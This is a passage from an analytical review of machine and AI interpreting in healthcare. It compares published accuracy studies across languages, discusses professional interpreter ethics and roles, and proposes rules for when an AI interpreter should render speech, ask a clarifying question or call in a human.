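The size of the gap is less certain. After a trial round, one researcher marked all the app's passages and the other marked all the interpreters', so a difference in strictness would look like a difference in accuracy. The two agreed well on the 20 passages they both marked, with a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. Any difference in strictness could also affect the clinical ratings, because the clinician reviewed only passages the researchers had flagged for linguistic errors. Yet in Burmese the app has eight clinically wrong passages and only four linguistically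 wrong ones, which the paper doesn't explain.

The interpreters had each taken a four-week course and none held national board certification, so they did not set an especially high standard for comparison. The Amharic interpreter made nine linguistic errors to the app's six. Feinberg and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect one person's work and shouldn't be generalised to Amharic interpreters.

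### LingualAI against certified interpreters

Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LingualAI*, tested an app developed at their own institution, UTHealth Houston. Native speakers acted out three scripted ear, nose and throat consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient. The scripts had 33 lines, 18 for the clinician and 15 for the patient. LingualAI and two certified medical interpreters interpreted every line. Nine bilingual clinicians then rated the recordings from 1 to 5 on twelve qualities, without knowing which were the app's.

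This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new option is worse than the existing one by more than a margin fixed beforehand, in this case 0.30 points. LingualAI would pass on a given quality if the whole confidence interval for the interpreters' lead over it was below that margin.

The app passed on two of the three primary measures, terminology (4.75 against the interpreters' average of 4.81) and adequacy of meaning (4.70 against 4.82). It failed on the third, clarity (4.36 against 4.88). The interpreters' biggest lead was in fluency, 4.86 to 3.72. The paper is inconsistent about clarity. Its results treat clarity as a primary measure, but its methods section lists it among the voice measures, as does the abstract of the preprint of *Evaluating LingualAI*. If clarity is a voice measure, there are only two primary measures and the app passed on both.

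The raters often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because the researchers wanted first impressions and gave the raters no shared practice. Some raters tired of the task, and only four rated the third consultation. When the researchers tightened the margin to 0.20 for the first two consultations, only terminology still passed.

Average scores can also hide the errors that matter most. If one dangerous line out of 33 scores 1 and the rest score 5, the average is 4.88. That loss of 0.12 points is about the gap in adequacy that this trial found. Singh and colleagues reviewed the recordings and concluded that most of the remaining errors concerned delivery, so there may have been no such line, but a pass on average ratings doesn't rule one out.

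To remedy this, Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes that clinicians decide in advance which failures are unacceptable, and that any of these block deployment, however good the system's average performance. The paper's hypothetical example is a Somali-language system that misses a warning sign during follow-up after surgery. Hussein describes the framework as untested, but the rule would be easy to add to either of these trials.

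### Why the two results differ

Language accounts for much of the difference. The Texas trial tested LingualAI only in Spanish. In the study by Feinberg and colleagues, Google Translate made two clinically important errors in 14 Spanish passages and the interpreter made none, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Most of Google Translate's errors in that study were in languages that the Texas trial didn't test.

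The tests also used different kinds of speech. LingualAI's raters heard scripted lines, such as a question about whether the patient was still doing her nasal irrigations. Google Translate had to handle long, rambling passages, such as one in which a doctor mentioned a cyst, a clot, an infection and some swelling before finishing the thought. A single error meant the whole passage was marked wrong, whereas a rater in Texas could give a slightly flawed line a 4. LingualAI also corrects its transcripts using the earlier conversation and a medical vocabulary, which may have helped.

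The two studies differ in all these respects, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed. Running both apps on the same recordings of real Spanish consultations would begin to separate their effects. Until someone does, a fair reading is that AI interpreting from English into Spanish may be close to professional quality for simple exchanges, and that free voice translation is not safe to rely on for Burmese or Swahili.

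### Discharge instructions

Researchers have tested machine translation for longer on the written instructions that patients take home from hospital. In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) put 100 sets of emergency department instructions through Google Translate. It translated 92% of the 647 sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. Clinicians judged that 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could cause significant harm.

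Those percentages are of sentences, but each patient takes home a whole set of instructions, so the share of patients at risk could be higher. The 15 harmful sentences in the Spanish translations could have affected up to 15 of the 100 patients, and the 50 in the Chinese translations could have affected up to 50. For example, a doctor wrote "Hold the kidney medicine", meaning that the patient should stop taking it for now, but the Chinese translation told the patient to keep taking it.

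Unlike that study, *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared AI translations with human ones. The researchers had professionals and a Microsoft translation system each translate 34 sets of instructions issued at Seattle Children's Hospital into four languages, and divided them into 148 sections. Other professional translators, who didn't know which translations were the machine's, graded the errors after practising together.

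| Language | Sections with a clinically important error: AI | Sections: professional | Whole documents with one: AI | Whole documents: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the AI was about as safe as the professionals, since the difference in whole documents (eight against four) could be due to chance. In Somali, almost every section of the AI's translations had an important error. The graders also found a clinically important error in more than half of the professionals' Chinese documents, so either professional translation is worse than hospitals assume or the graders were strict. A hospital that saw only the AI's figures would not know that the same graders had found so many errors in professional work.

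The Seattle system used neural machine translation, software that only translates. The hospital had also considered a large language model, the kind of general system behind ChatGPT. The hospital's language staff preferred the translation software's output on a few samples, and its informatics leaders worried that a language model would invent content.

The most recent comparison to test language models on discharge instructions is *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026). An emergency doctor wrote four sets of instructions, and ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate translated them into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. The hospital's medical translators rated ChatGPT-4's translations 3.79 out of 5 on average, Copilot's 3.60 and Google Translate's 3.50. They found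 potentially harmful errors in the output of Copilot and Google Translate but none in ChatGPT-4's.

None of ChatGPT-4's 12 translations was harmful, but with so few, the true rate of harmful translations could still be about one in five. This study also had no human translations for comparison. It used the versions available in September 2024, and newer models may well do better.

The ranking of tools also changes with the language. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (2026) cites work by Rao and colleagues in which ChatGPT beat Google Translate in Spanish but lost to it in Vietnamese. According to *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026), an earlier evaluation found both tools comparable to professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but significantly worse in Haitian Creole.

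A single error rate for "AI translation" is therefore of little use without the language and tool it applies to. Specialist Language Courses, a medical English training company, reports that around 5% of AI-translated discharge instructions contain a serious error, but names neither. It took the figure from a research agenda in *npj Digital Medicine*, which took it from another study. The review *Beyond translation* (2026) includes both details when it reports a similar result from Kong and colleagues, who found potentially harmful errors in up to 6% of instruction sets in languages such as Russian, where ChatGPT-4 translated about 89% of sentences accurately and Google Translate about 80%.

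### Errors particular to machines

Most AI interpreters work as a chain in which one component turns speech into text, another translates the text, and a third reads the translation aloud. If the first component transcribes a dose of "fifteen" as "fifty", the other two will pass on the wrong dose even if they work correctly. Hlavac (2025) warns that errors can grow as they pass along the chain (*AUSIT Position Statement on the use of machine translation*, written for Australia's professional association of translators and interpreters). Some newer systems translate speech more directly to avoid this.

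Accents and dialects cause many of the mishearings. Tech Times UK's *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (2026) describes a telephone system called EMMA that was designed for English speakers but struggled with English-speaking patients in Rotherham, in northern England. Those patients could tell that the system had failed and go to the surgery in person. But a patient whose dialect of Arabic confuses an interpreting app doesn't notice the mistake, because it appears in the English output, which the patient can't understand.

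Even when the system recognizes speech correctly, it may choose a word that isn't the one used in the patient's country. The *intoxicado* case shows how much a regional meaning can matter. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), a pilot study of the language model Claude Sonnet, reviewers found the translations clinically acceptable but flagged one case because of regional differences in Spanish vocabulary. The researchers suggest telling the model where the patient comes from.

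Machines also translate mistakes literally where a person would understand what was meant. One doctor in the study by Khoong and colleagues typed "low back stain" instead of "low back strain". Google Translate translated "stain" as a patch in Spanish and a spot in Chinese. The abbreviation "ED", for emergency department, became "education department" in Chinese. Sentences with spelling or grammar errors had 2.6 times the odds of an inaccurate translation in both languages.

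Many languages require details that English leaves out, and a translation system has to supply them. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) documents this in questions translated for testing AI models. One question concerned a 14-year-old boy who had grown breasts. The French version later called him *cette patiente*, a female patient, which made a symptom needing an explanation look like normal puberty. The paper also describes a Danish question that gave the size of a plot of land first as 200 acres and then as 200 hectares, which is about two and a half times as large. Anyone who builds a test for an AI interpreter by machine-translating English questions may get a faulty test.

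A language model can also produce fluent content with no basis in what anyone said, for example when there is a gap in the audio. Neither of the two interpreting trials counted invented content separately, so they don't show how often it happens.

Lopez Vera argues that AI systems, unlike interpreters, deliver everything with the same apparent confidence, but cites an article about AI in scientific research, which is weak evidence about interpreting. Whether a system signals doubt also depends on its design. Singh and colleagues say that LingualAI monitors its own confidence and can call in a human, though their trial did not test whether it calls one in at the right moments.

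Machine errors also differ in scale. An interpreter who misunderstands a drug name misleads her own patients, but an AI system may repeat the same error in every hospital that uses it until the system is updated. An update may remove the error or introduce another, so test results apply to one version of a system, and the tests need repeating when it changes.

### Choosing where to use it

Hlavac sets out a scale of six arrangements for interpreting, from a human interpreter working alone to a machine working alone. In between, an interpreter may use AI to catch names and numbers, or have a machine-translated transcript to consult. Further along the scale, the machine interprets while a person listens and steps in at once, or corrects misunderstandings afterwards.

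AUSIT represents people whose livelihoods AI threatens, so it has an interest in recommending human interpreters. Its conditions for using AI are still reasonable. Providers should tell people that a machine is interpreting, let them refuse without penalty, and let them switch to a human at any time. They should also explain how to complain and who is liable for errors.

MultiLingual's *SAFE AI Task Force and CoSET Release "AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit"* describes the first part of a buyer's guide that addresses similar concerns. It was published by the SAFE AI Task Force, a US-based group of interpreting organisations and specialists, and CoSET, a coalition for sign language equity in technology. Its five checklists cover the organisation's readiness, the setting, the risk of each use, the vendor and the contract. Buyers use the risk checklist to score each use and define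 when a human must take over, and the contract guidance includes a mandatory pilot and human backup. The toolkit leaves performance metrics for its second part. MultiLingual's *CoSET SAFE AI Task Force Proposes a Risk Framework for Automated Interpreting* adds a principle called "Deaf-Safe", under which technology should widen access without causing dangerous miscommunication. According to Hlavac, no software in late 2025 could interpret a patient's signing into speech or text, so a two-way conversation still needed a human.

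In a February 2026 paper summarised in Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different*, Anyaegbuna and colleagues at Stanford propose judging a translation by whether patients who receive it understand what to do as well as those given a certified human translation do. This catches a leaflet that is accurate but too difficult to follow. The test has to check for safe behaviour, as theirs does, because a patient may perfectly understand a leaflet that wrongly says to keep taking the kidney medicine.

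They would require more evidence for some uses than for others. Where evidence is already strong, as they believe it is for Spanish with the model GPT-4o, hospitals could skip new baseline studies and monitor performance. For new applications, high-risk uses and languages with little digital text, an independent body would have to run a study before deployment and enter it in a public register, so that unfavourable results couldn't go unreported. Their standard suits written instructions best, because in a conversation the hospital also needs to know whether the doctor understood the patient.

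These proposals have much in common. A hospital can apply them by considering what harm a mistake could do, whether there will be time to correct it, how well the system handles the language, and who else could interpret.

| Situation | Possible mistake | Chance to correct it | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing a Spanish speaker to the X-ray department | The patient goes to the wrong floor | Within minutes | AI alone |
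| Written discharge instructions in Spanish | The patient takes the wrong dose at home | Only if someone notices in time | AI draft, with a qualified translator's review |
| Consent to a planned operation, in any language | The patient agrees to something she did not understand | None after the operation | Professional interpreter, even if the appointment has to move |
| A Burmese speaker with chest pain at night, with no interpreter available | The doctor misses a heart attack | Very little | AI alongside examination and tests, while staff keep looking for an interpreter |

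Singh and colleagues propose using AI for routine exchanges and calling in an interpreter for high-stakes decisions, emotional conversations, ambiguous terms or low confidence, or when someone asks for one. A hospital can book an interpreter in advance for a consent discussion, but it is much harder to notice when a routine conversation starts to need one. In Lopez Vera's example, a patient at a routine check-up mentions pressure in her chest and the app translates this as "discomfort". The app detects no ambiguity, the doctor hears a minor complaint, and nobody asks for an interpreter. Hospitals should therefore be slower to use AI for taking a history than for giving directions, even if the visit is routine.

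### When the alternative is nobody

For many patients, the alternative to an AI system is no professional language help. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in that language. Professional translation of such instructions commonly takes several days, according to Martos and colleagues, but the patient goes home the same afternoon. Singh and colleagues estimate that a ten-minute conversation costs three or four cents with LingualAI, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 with an interpreter by phone or video.

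Waterford News & Star's *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times* (2026) reports that the Dublin hospital is looking for technology to help meet its demand for interpreters, which averages about 26 bookings a day. In the Monash Health trial, according to Lagonsin, the hospital network and the company Heidi are developing and evaluating the tool together. They are starting with commonly spoken languages, which is sensible for safety but leaves out the patients for whom interpreters are hardest to find.

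User satisfaction doesn't establish that such tools are accurate. Granger (2026), in *Improved translation services at Stockport NHS shortlisted for national patient experience awards*, describes how an English hospital was recognised for using a translation system called CardMedic. Patients may well prefer it to what they had before, but the recordings of human interpreters showed that patients' ratings are a poor measure of accuracy. Clinicians' impressions are also uncertain evidence. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on live voice translation in which health professionals said they had achieved their goals in more than 80% of consultations but were satisfied with the communication in only 54%.

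There is surprisingly little direct evidence that AI is better than nothing. Feinberg, Singh and Martos all compared it with trained people, and none included a group with an untrained relative or no interpreter. *Beyond translation* says that any language assistance improves comprehension, adherence and satisfaction compared with ad hoc efforts, but it cites a study of how accurately sentences were translated, not of those outcomes.

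The case for using it anyway is strong in Spanish. If AI instructions are about as safe as a professional's, giving a patient English she can't read doesn't make her safer. The same reasoning may fail in Somali, where 92% of the AI's sections had an important error. A patient with no instructions knows she has none and may phone the hospital or ask a neighbour, but a patient with wrong instructions may try to follow them. In the Seattle study, for example, one translation told the patient to check that the "test tube", rather than the feeding tube, was in place before each feed. Khoong and colleagues recommend also handing over the English version, with a warning that a machine made the translation. A bilingual neighbour could then at least check the translation against the English.

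Lopez Vera worries about what happens once hospitals get used to AI, and sets aside the question of whether it is better than nothing. A manager who sees the app used whenever an interpreter is unavailable may stop paying for interpreters, and then there is no alternative. Hospitals can guard against this by recording the language and the length of the wait each time staff use AI because no interpreter is available. If the same language keeps appearing in that record, the hospital should hire someone who speaks it.

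## When human interpreters render, clarify or step in

Nobody in a consultation can check a human interpreter either, so the profession relies on rules of conduct. In American health care, many of these rules come from *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), a list of 32 standards from the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC). Courts and conferences expect different behaviour from interpreters. Researchers have also found hospital interpreters doing things that the NCIHC standards forbid.

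### The 2005 standards

Under the standards, an interpreter renders everything each speaker says, even when it seems rude, irrelevant or repetitive, without adding, omitting or substituting anything. She keeps the speaker's tone and level of language. If the doctor uses a medical term that has an equivalent in the patient's language, the interpreter uses that equivalent, though she may ask the doctor to put it more simply. If she leaves out an important word, she corrects the mistake as soon as possible. She also maintains transparency by telling both parties whenever she speaks for herself and what she said.

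When an interpreter passes on everything the patient says, the doctor can draw conclusions from what she doesn't hear. If she hears nothing about an allergy, she can assume the patient didn't mention one. Once the interpreter starts dropping remarks that seem unimportant, she can no longer tell whether the patient never mentioned an allergy or the interpreter left it out.

An interpreter who keeps the doctor's level of language also helps her notice what she needs to explain, because a patient who hears a technical word may look puzzled. If the interpreter simplifies the word without telling her, this patient understands, but the doctor goes on using it with patients whose interpreters don't simplify.

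The duty to correct mistakes is weaker than it looks because it relies on interpreters to report their own. An interpreter can't report a mistake she doesn't recognize, such as a word she has always misunderstood, and she may not want to report an embarrassing one.

Transparency, which requires interpreters to announce their own explanations, is the one rule that the parties can partly enforce. A doctor who doesn't know the language can still notice when a long unannounced exchange breaks the rule, but she won't notice a few words of unannounced advice.

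### The draft revision

NCIHC has been rewriting its 2005 standards. According to its *Code of Ethics Feedback Survey*, it consulted interpreters, trainers, patients and clinicians in 2024, revised the documents and then asked interpreters to comment. The *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)* was still a draft in mid-2026, and NCIHC's home page, *Mission Statement*, had no announcement of a final version in early December, so the 2005 standards appear to remain in force.

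NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* describes a move away from strict rules towards judging each decision by its likely results. Many interpreters had little or no formal training when NCIHC wrote the original standards, but many now have decades of experience. NCIHC compares interpreters with nurses, teachers and therapists, who must also adapt general principles to particular people.

The draft keeps the duty to convey everything, including side comments and pleasantries. For people who cannot check the interpretation, the main change is in how interpreters handle their own mistakes. In NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples*, which accompanies the draft, an interpreter who notices her own error considers how much it matters to the goals of the conversation and whether this is the right time to correct it.

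Interpreters cannot realistically announce every error, because those in the recorded visits made dozens each and the interruptions would make conversation impossible. But this leaves the interpreter to decide alone which of her errors count, and embarrassment gives her a motive to dismiss an error as trivial. A short list of errors that she must always correct, such as wrong doses and missed allergies, would limit the harm.

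The draft is also more permissive about information. An interpreter may tell the parties about a transport scheme, or pass on something relevant she learned while interpreting for the same patient before, if nobody else is going to mention it. She may not recommend anything. Pointing out an overlooked life-threatening allergy, which NCIHC treated as advocacy in 2005, would normally count as sharing information under the draft. Advocacy starts only if the person who could fix the problem has heard about it and done nothing, and there is objective evidence of serious, imminent harm.

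### Four roles, least intrusive first

American interpreters commonly learn four roles. In *The Role of the Health Care Interpreter*, a paper for NCIHC, Avery (2001) credits the interpreter trainer Cynthia Roat with the "incremental intervention" model, in which an interpreter moves from one role to the next only as far as the parties need. The California Healthcare Interpreting Association's standards (CHIA, 2017) use slightly different names for the same roles.

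| Role | When the interpreter adopts it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conduit | By default | Renders "stop if you get a rash" as it stands |
| Clarifier | Somebody seems confused by a word, or it has no equivalent | Tells both parties that "rash" seems unclear, and asks the doctor to describe one |
| Cultural broker | A difference in customs or beliefs is causing a misunderstanding | Tells both parties that the patient's religious fast may conflict with taking a pill at midday |
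| Advocate | The patient's health, safety or dignity is at risk and nobody is dealing with it | Presses a doctor who has ignored the patient's report of an allergy |

Training materials differ on who should explain a term that needs clarifying. In *Role of the Interpreter* (2010), a training handout, the interpreter asks the speaker to clarify and never does it on her own. In Think Cultural Health's *Working with an Interpreter*, a handout from the US health department, the interpreter explains the term herself. The patient may understand either way, but a doctor who explains the term knows what the patient should have heard, while a doctor who leaves it to the interpreter knows only that some explanation took place. NCIHC's *Cultural Competence*, apparently from an earlier version of the draft code, partly addresses this by having an interpreter who has found her own way to express an untranslatable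 term consider whether she has told the speaker how she put it.

Interpreters have several reasons to start with the least intrusive role. The later roles require more skill, and an interpreter who explains a patient's culture may be describing her own, because people who share a language can differ in region, class, education and religion. CHIA also warns that a doctor may resent an interpreter who challenges him and treat the patient worse. An interpreter who acts without asking the patient may also take over a decision that belongs to the patient. In one of NCIHC's draft scenarios, an interpreter asked a patient whether she should object to a surgeon's rudeness. The patient said no, because he wanted a skilled surgeon and didn't care about manners.

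As an interpreter moves from rendering to clarifying to stepping in, more of what the parties hear comes from the interpreter. The doctor cannot check these additions against her own words, even in principle, because they don't translate anything she said.

Knowing when to step in is difficult. Unless communication is seriously impaired, CHIA prefers interpreters to wait until one of the parties asks for help. This leaves the parties in control of the conversation, but a patient who doesn't realise they have misunderstood won't ask. Often only the interpreter has heard enough to suspect a problem. Under NCIHC's draft, interpreters act on a probable misunderstanding if the parties aren't addressing it themselves, which catches more of these cases but also causes more interruptions.

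Interpreters sometimes have to set transparency aside too. In another of the draft's scenarios, a patient kept someone on the phone throughout an appointment, and the video interpreter suspected that this person was abusing the patient. She found a reason for the clinician to carry the screen out of the room and told him there. He was inclined not to pursue it, but she persuaded him to find a safe way to ask, and her suspicion proved correct. Telling everyone would have alerted the abuser. CHIA likewise allows interpreters to speak privately in extreme circumstances, such as when a patient is in danger.

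### Courts and conferences

A doctor and patient both want the patient to get better, so an interpreter who helps them understand each other serves both. Avery points out that the parties in court are adversaries trying to make a point, with no shared understanding to reach. Clearing up a misunderstanding may help one side and hurt the other.

A court interpreter has to preserve a witness's vagueness. If a witness says that she saw the man "around then, more or less", a more precise rendering makes her sound more certain to the jury than she did in her own language. Asking her what she meant is a lawyer's job, and the lawyers may have good reasons not to ask.

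Conference interpreters take far more liberties. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025) summarises the advice of Roderick Jones, who wrote a textbook on conference interpreting. Jones holds that an interpreter should convey what the speaker meant, even if that means departing from the speaker's words. If a speaker says "million" but plainly means "billion", the interpreter should either correct it silently or signal doubt in a way that doesn't embarrass him. But the interpreter must leave deliberate statements as they are, including bad arguments, insults and lies.

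Jones also values brevity. As a rule of thumb, a conference interpreter who speaks after the speaker has finished should take about 75% of the original time. One who interprets while the speaker is talking may shorten "spin dryer, cooker, and vacuum cleaner" to "electrical appliances" to keep up. A reviewer who applied the medical studies' methods to good conference interpreting would find many omissions.

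One of Jones's reasons for repairing a speaker's slips is that listeners who hear a mistake may blame the interpreter and stop trusting her. Repairing them protects her reputation as well as the speaker's meaning. Listeners lose something if they stop trusting an accurate interpreter, but they also lose something if she hides the speaker's mistakes, and they can't tell when she does.

Silent correction also works only if the interpreter can recognise a slip. She probably can in a budget speech where all the other figures are in billions, but if a doctor prescribing an unfamiliar drug says "fifty milligrams", she can't know whether he meant fifteen. She can ask the doctor in a few seconds, whereas an interpreter in a conference booth usually can't interrupt the speech. This explains much of the difference between the medical and conference rules.

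When the interpreter herself is unsure, Jones's advice is closer to medical practice. She can generalise a minor detail she didn't catch. If she missed something important, she should ask the speaker or, when that is impossible, admit that she missed it. If poor sound keeps causing the problem, she should warn the audience or refuse to continue until conditions improve.

### What speech-translation researchers take from interpreters

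Sperber and colleagues at Apple turned to this literature because some studies had found that speech translation systems matched or beat human interpreters on accuracy measures, yet people often found the systems less helpful. They suggest that the measures miss much of what interpreters do, such as asking questions, admitting doubt and explaining unfamiliar references. A common scoring method compares a translation with a reference translation, so a system could lose marks for correcting a slip or adding a useful explanation.

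They think developers could produce many of these behaviours with prompts or with training on people's preferences. The hardest part may be choosing when to use each one. They also question whether people want a machine to behave like a human interpreter in every respect. Users might accept silent corrections from a person but not from a machine, or might accept a machine's corrections only if they appeared on screen. Showing a correction would at least let the speaker object to it.

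The paper draws mainly on conference interpreting and largely leaves out interpreted dialogue, as Sperber and colleagues acknowledge. A system that followed conference habits in a clinic would be dangerous, because it would shorten patients' answers and correct doctors' instructions without telling anyone. Sperber and colleagues call for studies of what users want, but they also cite an experiment in which natural intonation improved listeners' comprehension even though the listeners expressed no particular preference for it. So asking users which behaviour they like would not establish which one serves them best.

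### One answer in three settings

Suppose someone asks a woman through an interpreter, "Do you get chest pain when you climb stairs?" She replies, "My daughter moved to the fortieth floor in March. The lift was broken, and I had to sit down on the second landing. A neighbour brought me water. Now my daughter comes to me." She said earlier that the building has five floors, so by "fortieth" she presumably means "fourth".

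In a clinic, the interpreter gives the doctor the patient's whole story in the first person. The doctor learns, without getting a yes or no, that something made the patient stop after two flights and that the patient now avoids the stairs. That matters because a patient who avoids the stairs could truthfully say that she has no pain on them. If the doctor grows impatient, the interpreter may tell both parties, in her own voice, that the patient could be describing her symptoms through a story. NCIHC's draft lists a similar remark among the observations interpreters may share. The interpreter renders "fortieth" as she heard it. If she suspects that she misheard, she asks the patient and tells the doctor that she is asking.

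Now suppose the woman is suing her landlord over the broken lift, and his lawyer asks the question. The court interpreter gives the same full rendering, including "fortieth", but makes no remark about storytelling, because excusing an indirect answer would help the woman's case. If the lawyer wants a yes or no, he can ask again or ask the judge to direct her to answer. He may also use the impossible floor number to cast doubt on her memory, which he couldn't do if the interpreter silently corrected it.

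If the woman were on a panel at a heart disease conference, the interpreter in the booth might say, "My daughter moved to the fourth floor. The lift was broken and I had to rest on the way up, so now she visits me." The interpreter has corrected the floor, dropped the neighbour and added "so" to make the connection plain. For most of the audience this is better than a full but rushed rendering, though a cardiologist might have wanted to know that the woman managed only two flights.

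The interpreter may not simply answer "yes" in any of these settings. The woman never mentioned pain, and breathlessness or a bad knee could also have made her sit down.

### The dispute over the conduit ideal

Hospital interpreters sometimes decide for themselves what an answer amounts to. Davidson (2000), in *The interpreter as institutional gatekeeper*, studied interpreters in conversations between Spanish-speaking patients and English-speaking doctors in internal medicine. He found that the interpreters took an active part in diagnosis, which depends on judging which of a patient's remarks are relevant. The abstract of a 2009 reprint of the study adds that interpreters tended to side with the institution, and that their main priority was to keep the interview on track and the doctor on schedule. The interpreters in the Hmong consultations, who summarised patients' stories about pain,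 may have been doing something similar.

CHIA cites research by Cecilia Wadensjö, Claudia Angelelli and others that treats the interpreter as a participant in the conversation. It rejects the idea that language carries meaning unchanged from one person to another, since words and concepts don't match one to one across languages. Some of the interpreters whose views Avery reports go further and regard complete neutrality as morally irresponsible when communication is plainly failing. They say that such neutrality favours the doctor, who already has more power, and that most interpreters trained to be neutral "guiltily incorporate other approaches".

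Defenders of the conduit role reply that it is hard enough to ensure quality when interpreters only interpret. They say that adding cultural explanation gives interpreters more ways to go wrong, and lets hospitals treat them as a quick fix while doctors learn nothing about their patients. A strict rule is also easier to audit, because a bilingual reviewer can compare a recording with the renderings and mark every departure. If interpreters may depart from the original whenever it helps the conversation, the reviewer also has to decide whether each departure was wise, and a careless interpreter can defend almost any departure as a matter of judgement.

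The observational studies show that interpreters often don't act as conduits, but not that they shouldn't. Davidson's findings arguably help defenders of the conduit role. The interpreters he studied used their influence mainly to keep the doctor on schedule, which is poor support for giving interpreters more discretion. In the Northern California recordings, trained professionals answered for a speaker far less often than ad hoc interpreters did, so training and professional rules may well restrain this crudest form of steering. In a 2000 article, Bolden describes an earlier study of an interpreter who answered questions himself and ignored or mistranslated what he couldn't follow. The study attributed this to his weak language skills and his failure to understand the role, so his behaviour is little evidence of whether a competent, trained interpreter can follow a strict rule.

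Santamaría argues that interpreters rarely choose their degree of involvement freely, because the parties signal how much involvement they want. A doctor who says "just find out if she's in pain" is inviting the interpreter to take over the questioning and report a result. Hospitals that want complete renderings need to train their doctors to ask for them.

The argument about auditing is sound, but auditing needs a recording and a bilingual reviewer, and most consultations have neither. The rule is also less precise than it seems. Avery reports that NCIHC's working group continued to disagree about whether accuracy requires an interpreter to mimic a speaker's emotional tone. An interpreter can also pass the audit while communication fails, for example by accurately relaying an instruction to take a pill with lunch to a fasting patient and not mentioning the fast.

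A different problem with judging interpreters by outcomes is that they seldom learn what the outcome was. A nurse or teacher can often see whether a decision worked, but an interpreter who decides that a detail is unimportant usually leaves before anyone knows, and may lack the training to judge. CHIA discusses a patient who tells the interpreter something medically important and then says not to tell the doctor. It observes that the interpreter doesn't have the medical knowledge to decide whether silence is safe, and recommends exploring the patient's concerns. One option it gives is to encourage the patient to tell the doctor directly.

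Interpreters can have discretion over when to step in or decline to interpret, and still be strictly required to say when they do. Avery quotes a Navajo interpreter who cannot say certain things to people older than herself, or to members of her husband's clan. A rule that she must interpret everything won't change that, and she may break it without telling anyone. If she says there is something she cannot interpret, the doctor can look for another interpreter. Disclosure also helps when an interpreter wants to mention a patient's fast. If she announces that she is speaking for herself, both parties know the words are hers, the patient can correct her if she has misjudged him, and the doctor can ask him about it. The doctor still can't tell whether she described the fast correctly to the patient, but if there is a recording, the announcement shows a bilingual reviewer where to look.

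## Setting the rule for an AI intermediary: translate, ask or explain

A human interpreter decides in the moment whether to relay a sentence, ask about it or explain it. Whoever sets up an AI interpreter has to make many of those decisions in advance, and the system then applies them in every conversation.

### Five possible actions

The roles that human interpreters learn suggest five actions for a machine.

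| Action | Trigger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Render | The system heard the words clearly, and they have one plausible meaning or the other language can keep the ambiguity | The patient says her knee hurts, and the doctor hears exactly that |
| Render with a marked note | The other language forces a choice or lacks an equivalent, and the listener can easily settle the matter | The doctor says "your sister". Vietnamese normally distinguishes older from younger sisters, so the system picks one and says that the doctor didn't specify |
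| Ask the speaker | The system may have misheard, or the words have two meanings that would lead the listener to act differently | "Did you say fifteen milligrams or fifty?" |
| Alert both parties | The renderings seem correct but the parties are at cross purposes, or the system discovers its own earlier mistake | The doctor is asking about the left knee and the patient is describing the right |
| Stop and call a human | Two attempts to clear something up have failed, the system handles the dialect badly, the hospital reserves the task for people, or somebody asks for a person | The conversation turns to consent for an operation |

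The system should check what it heard before it considers what the words mean, and it has to know who spoke. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026) tested five systems that interpret between English and Chinese and found that none of them showed in its output when the speaker changed. When two people's words run together, the meaning can reverse. If a doctor asks about chest pain and the daughter says yes while the patient says no, the system should ask them to speak one at a time.

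The transparency rule for human interpreters applies here too, so every action apart from plain rendering requires an announcement to both parties.

### When a question is worth asking

The Spanish word *mareado* can mean dizzy or nauseated, and a doctor would look for different causes in each case. Suppose a patient says she is *mareada*, and the system puts the chance that she means dizzy at 70% and nauseated at 30%. A question costs a few seconds and a little patience, which we can call 1 unit. A wrong reading costs 40 units on average, since it would often be harmless but would sometimes send the doctor after the wrong illness. (These numbers are invented, and a hospital would have to choose its own.)

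If the system simply says "dizzy", the expected cost is 0.3 × 40 = 12. If it asks, and the answer settles the matter, the cost is 1. So it should ask. In general, it should ask when

probability of a wrong reading × cost of a wrong reading > cost of asking

The threshold is the harm done by asking divided by the harm done by a wrong reading, which here is 1/40, or 2.5%. If a wrong reading did ten times as much harm, the threshold would fall to 0.25%.

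The rule assumes that the answer removes all doubt. When it doesn't, the benefit of asking is the reduction in the chance of error multiplied by the harm an error would do. Some patients agree with whatever they hear, so "Do you mean dizzy?" might reduce the chance of error only from 30% to 25%, a benefit of 2 units if an error does 40 units of harm. "Is the room spinning, or do you feel you might vomit?" might reduce it from 30% to 2%, a benefit of 11.2 units.

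*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) requires a clarified version of an ambiguous question to have a single answer and preserve the original meaning. An interpreter's questions should meet a similar standard. "Do you feel unwell?" wouldn't distinguish between the two meanings of *mareada*, and "Do you have a headache?" would introduce a different complaint.

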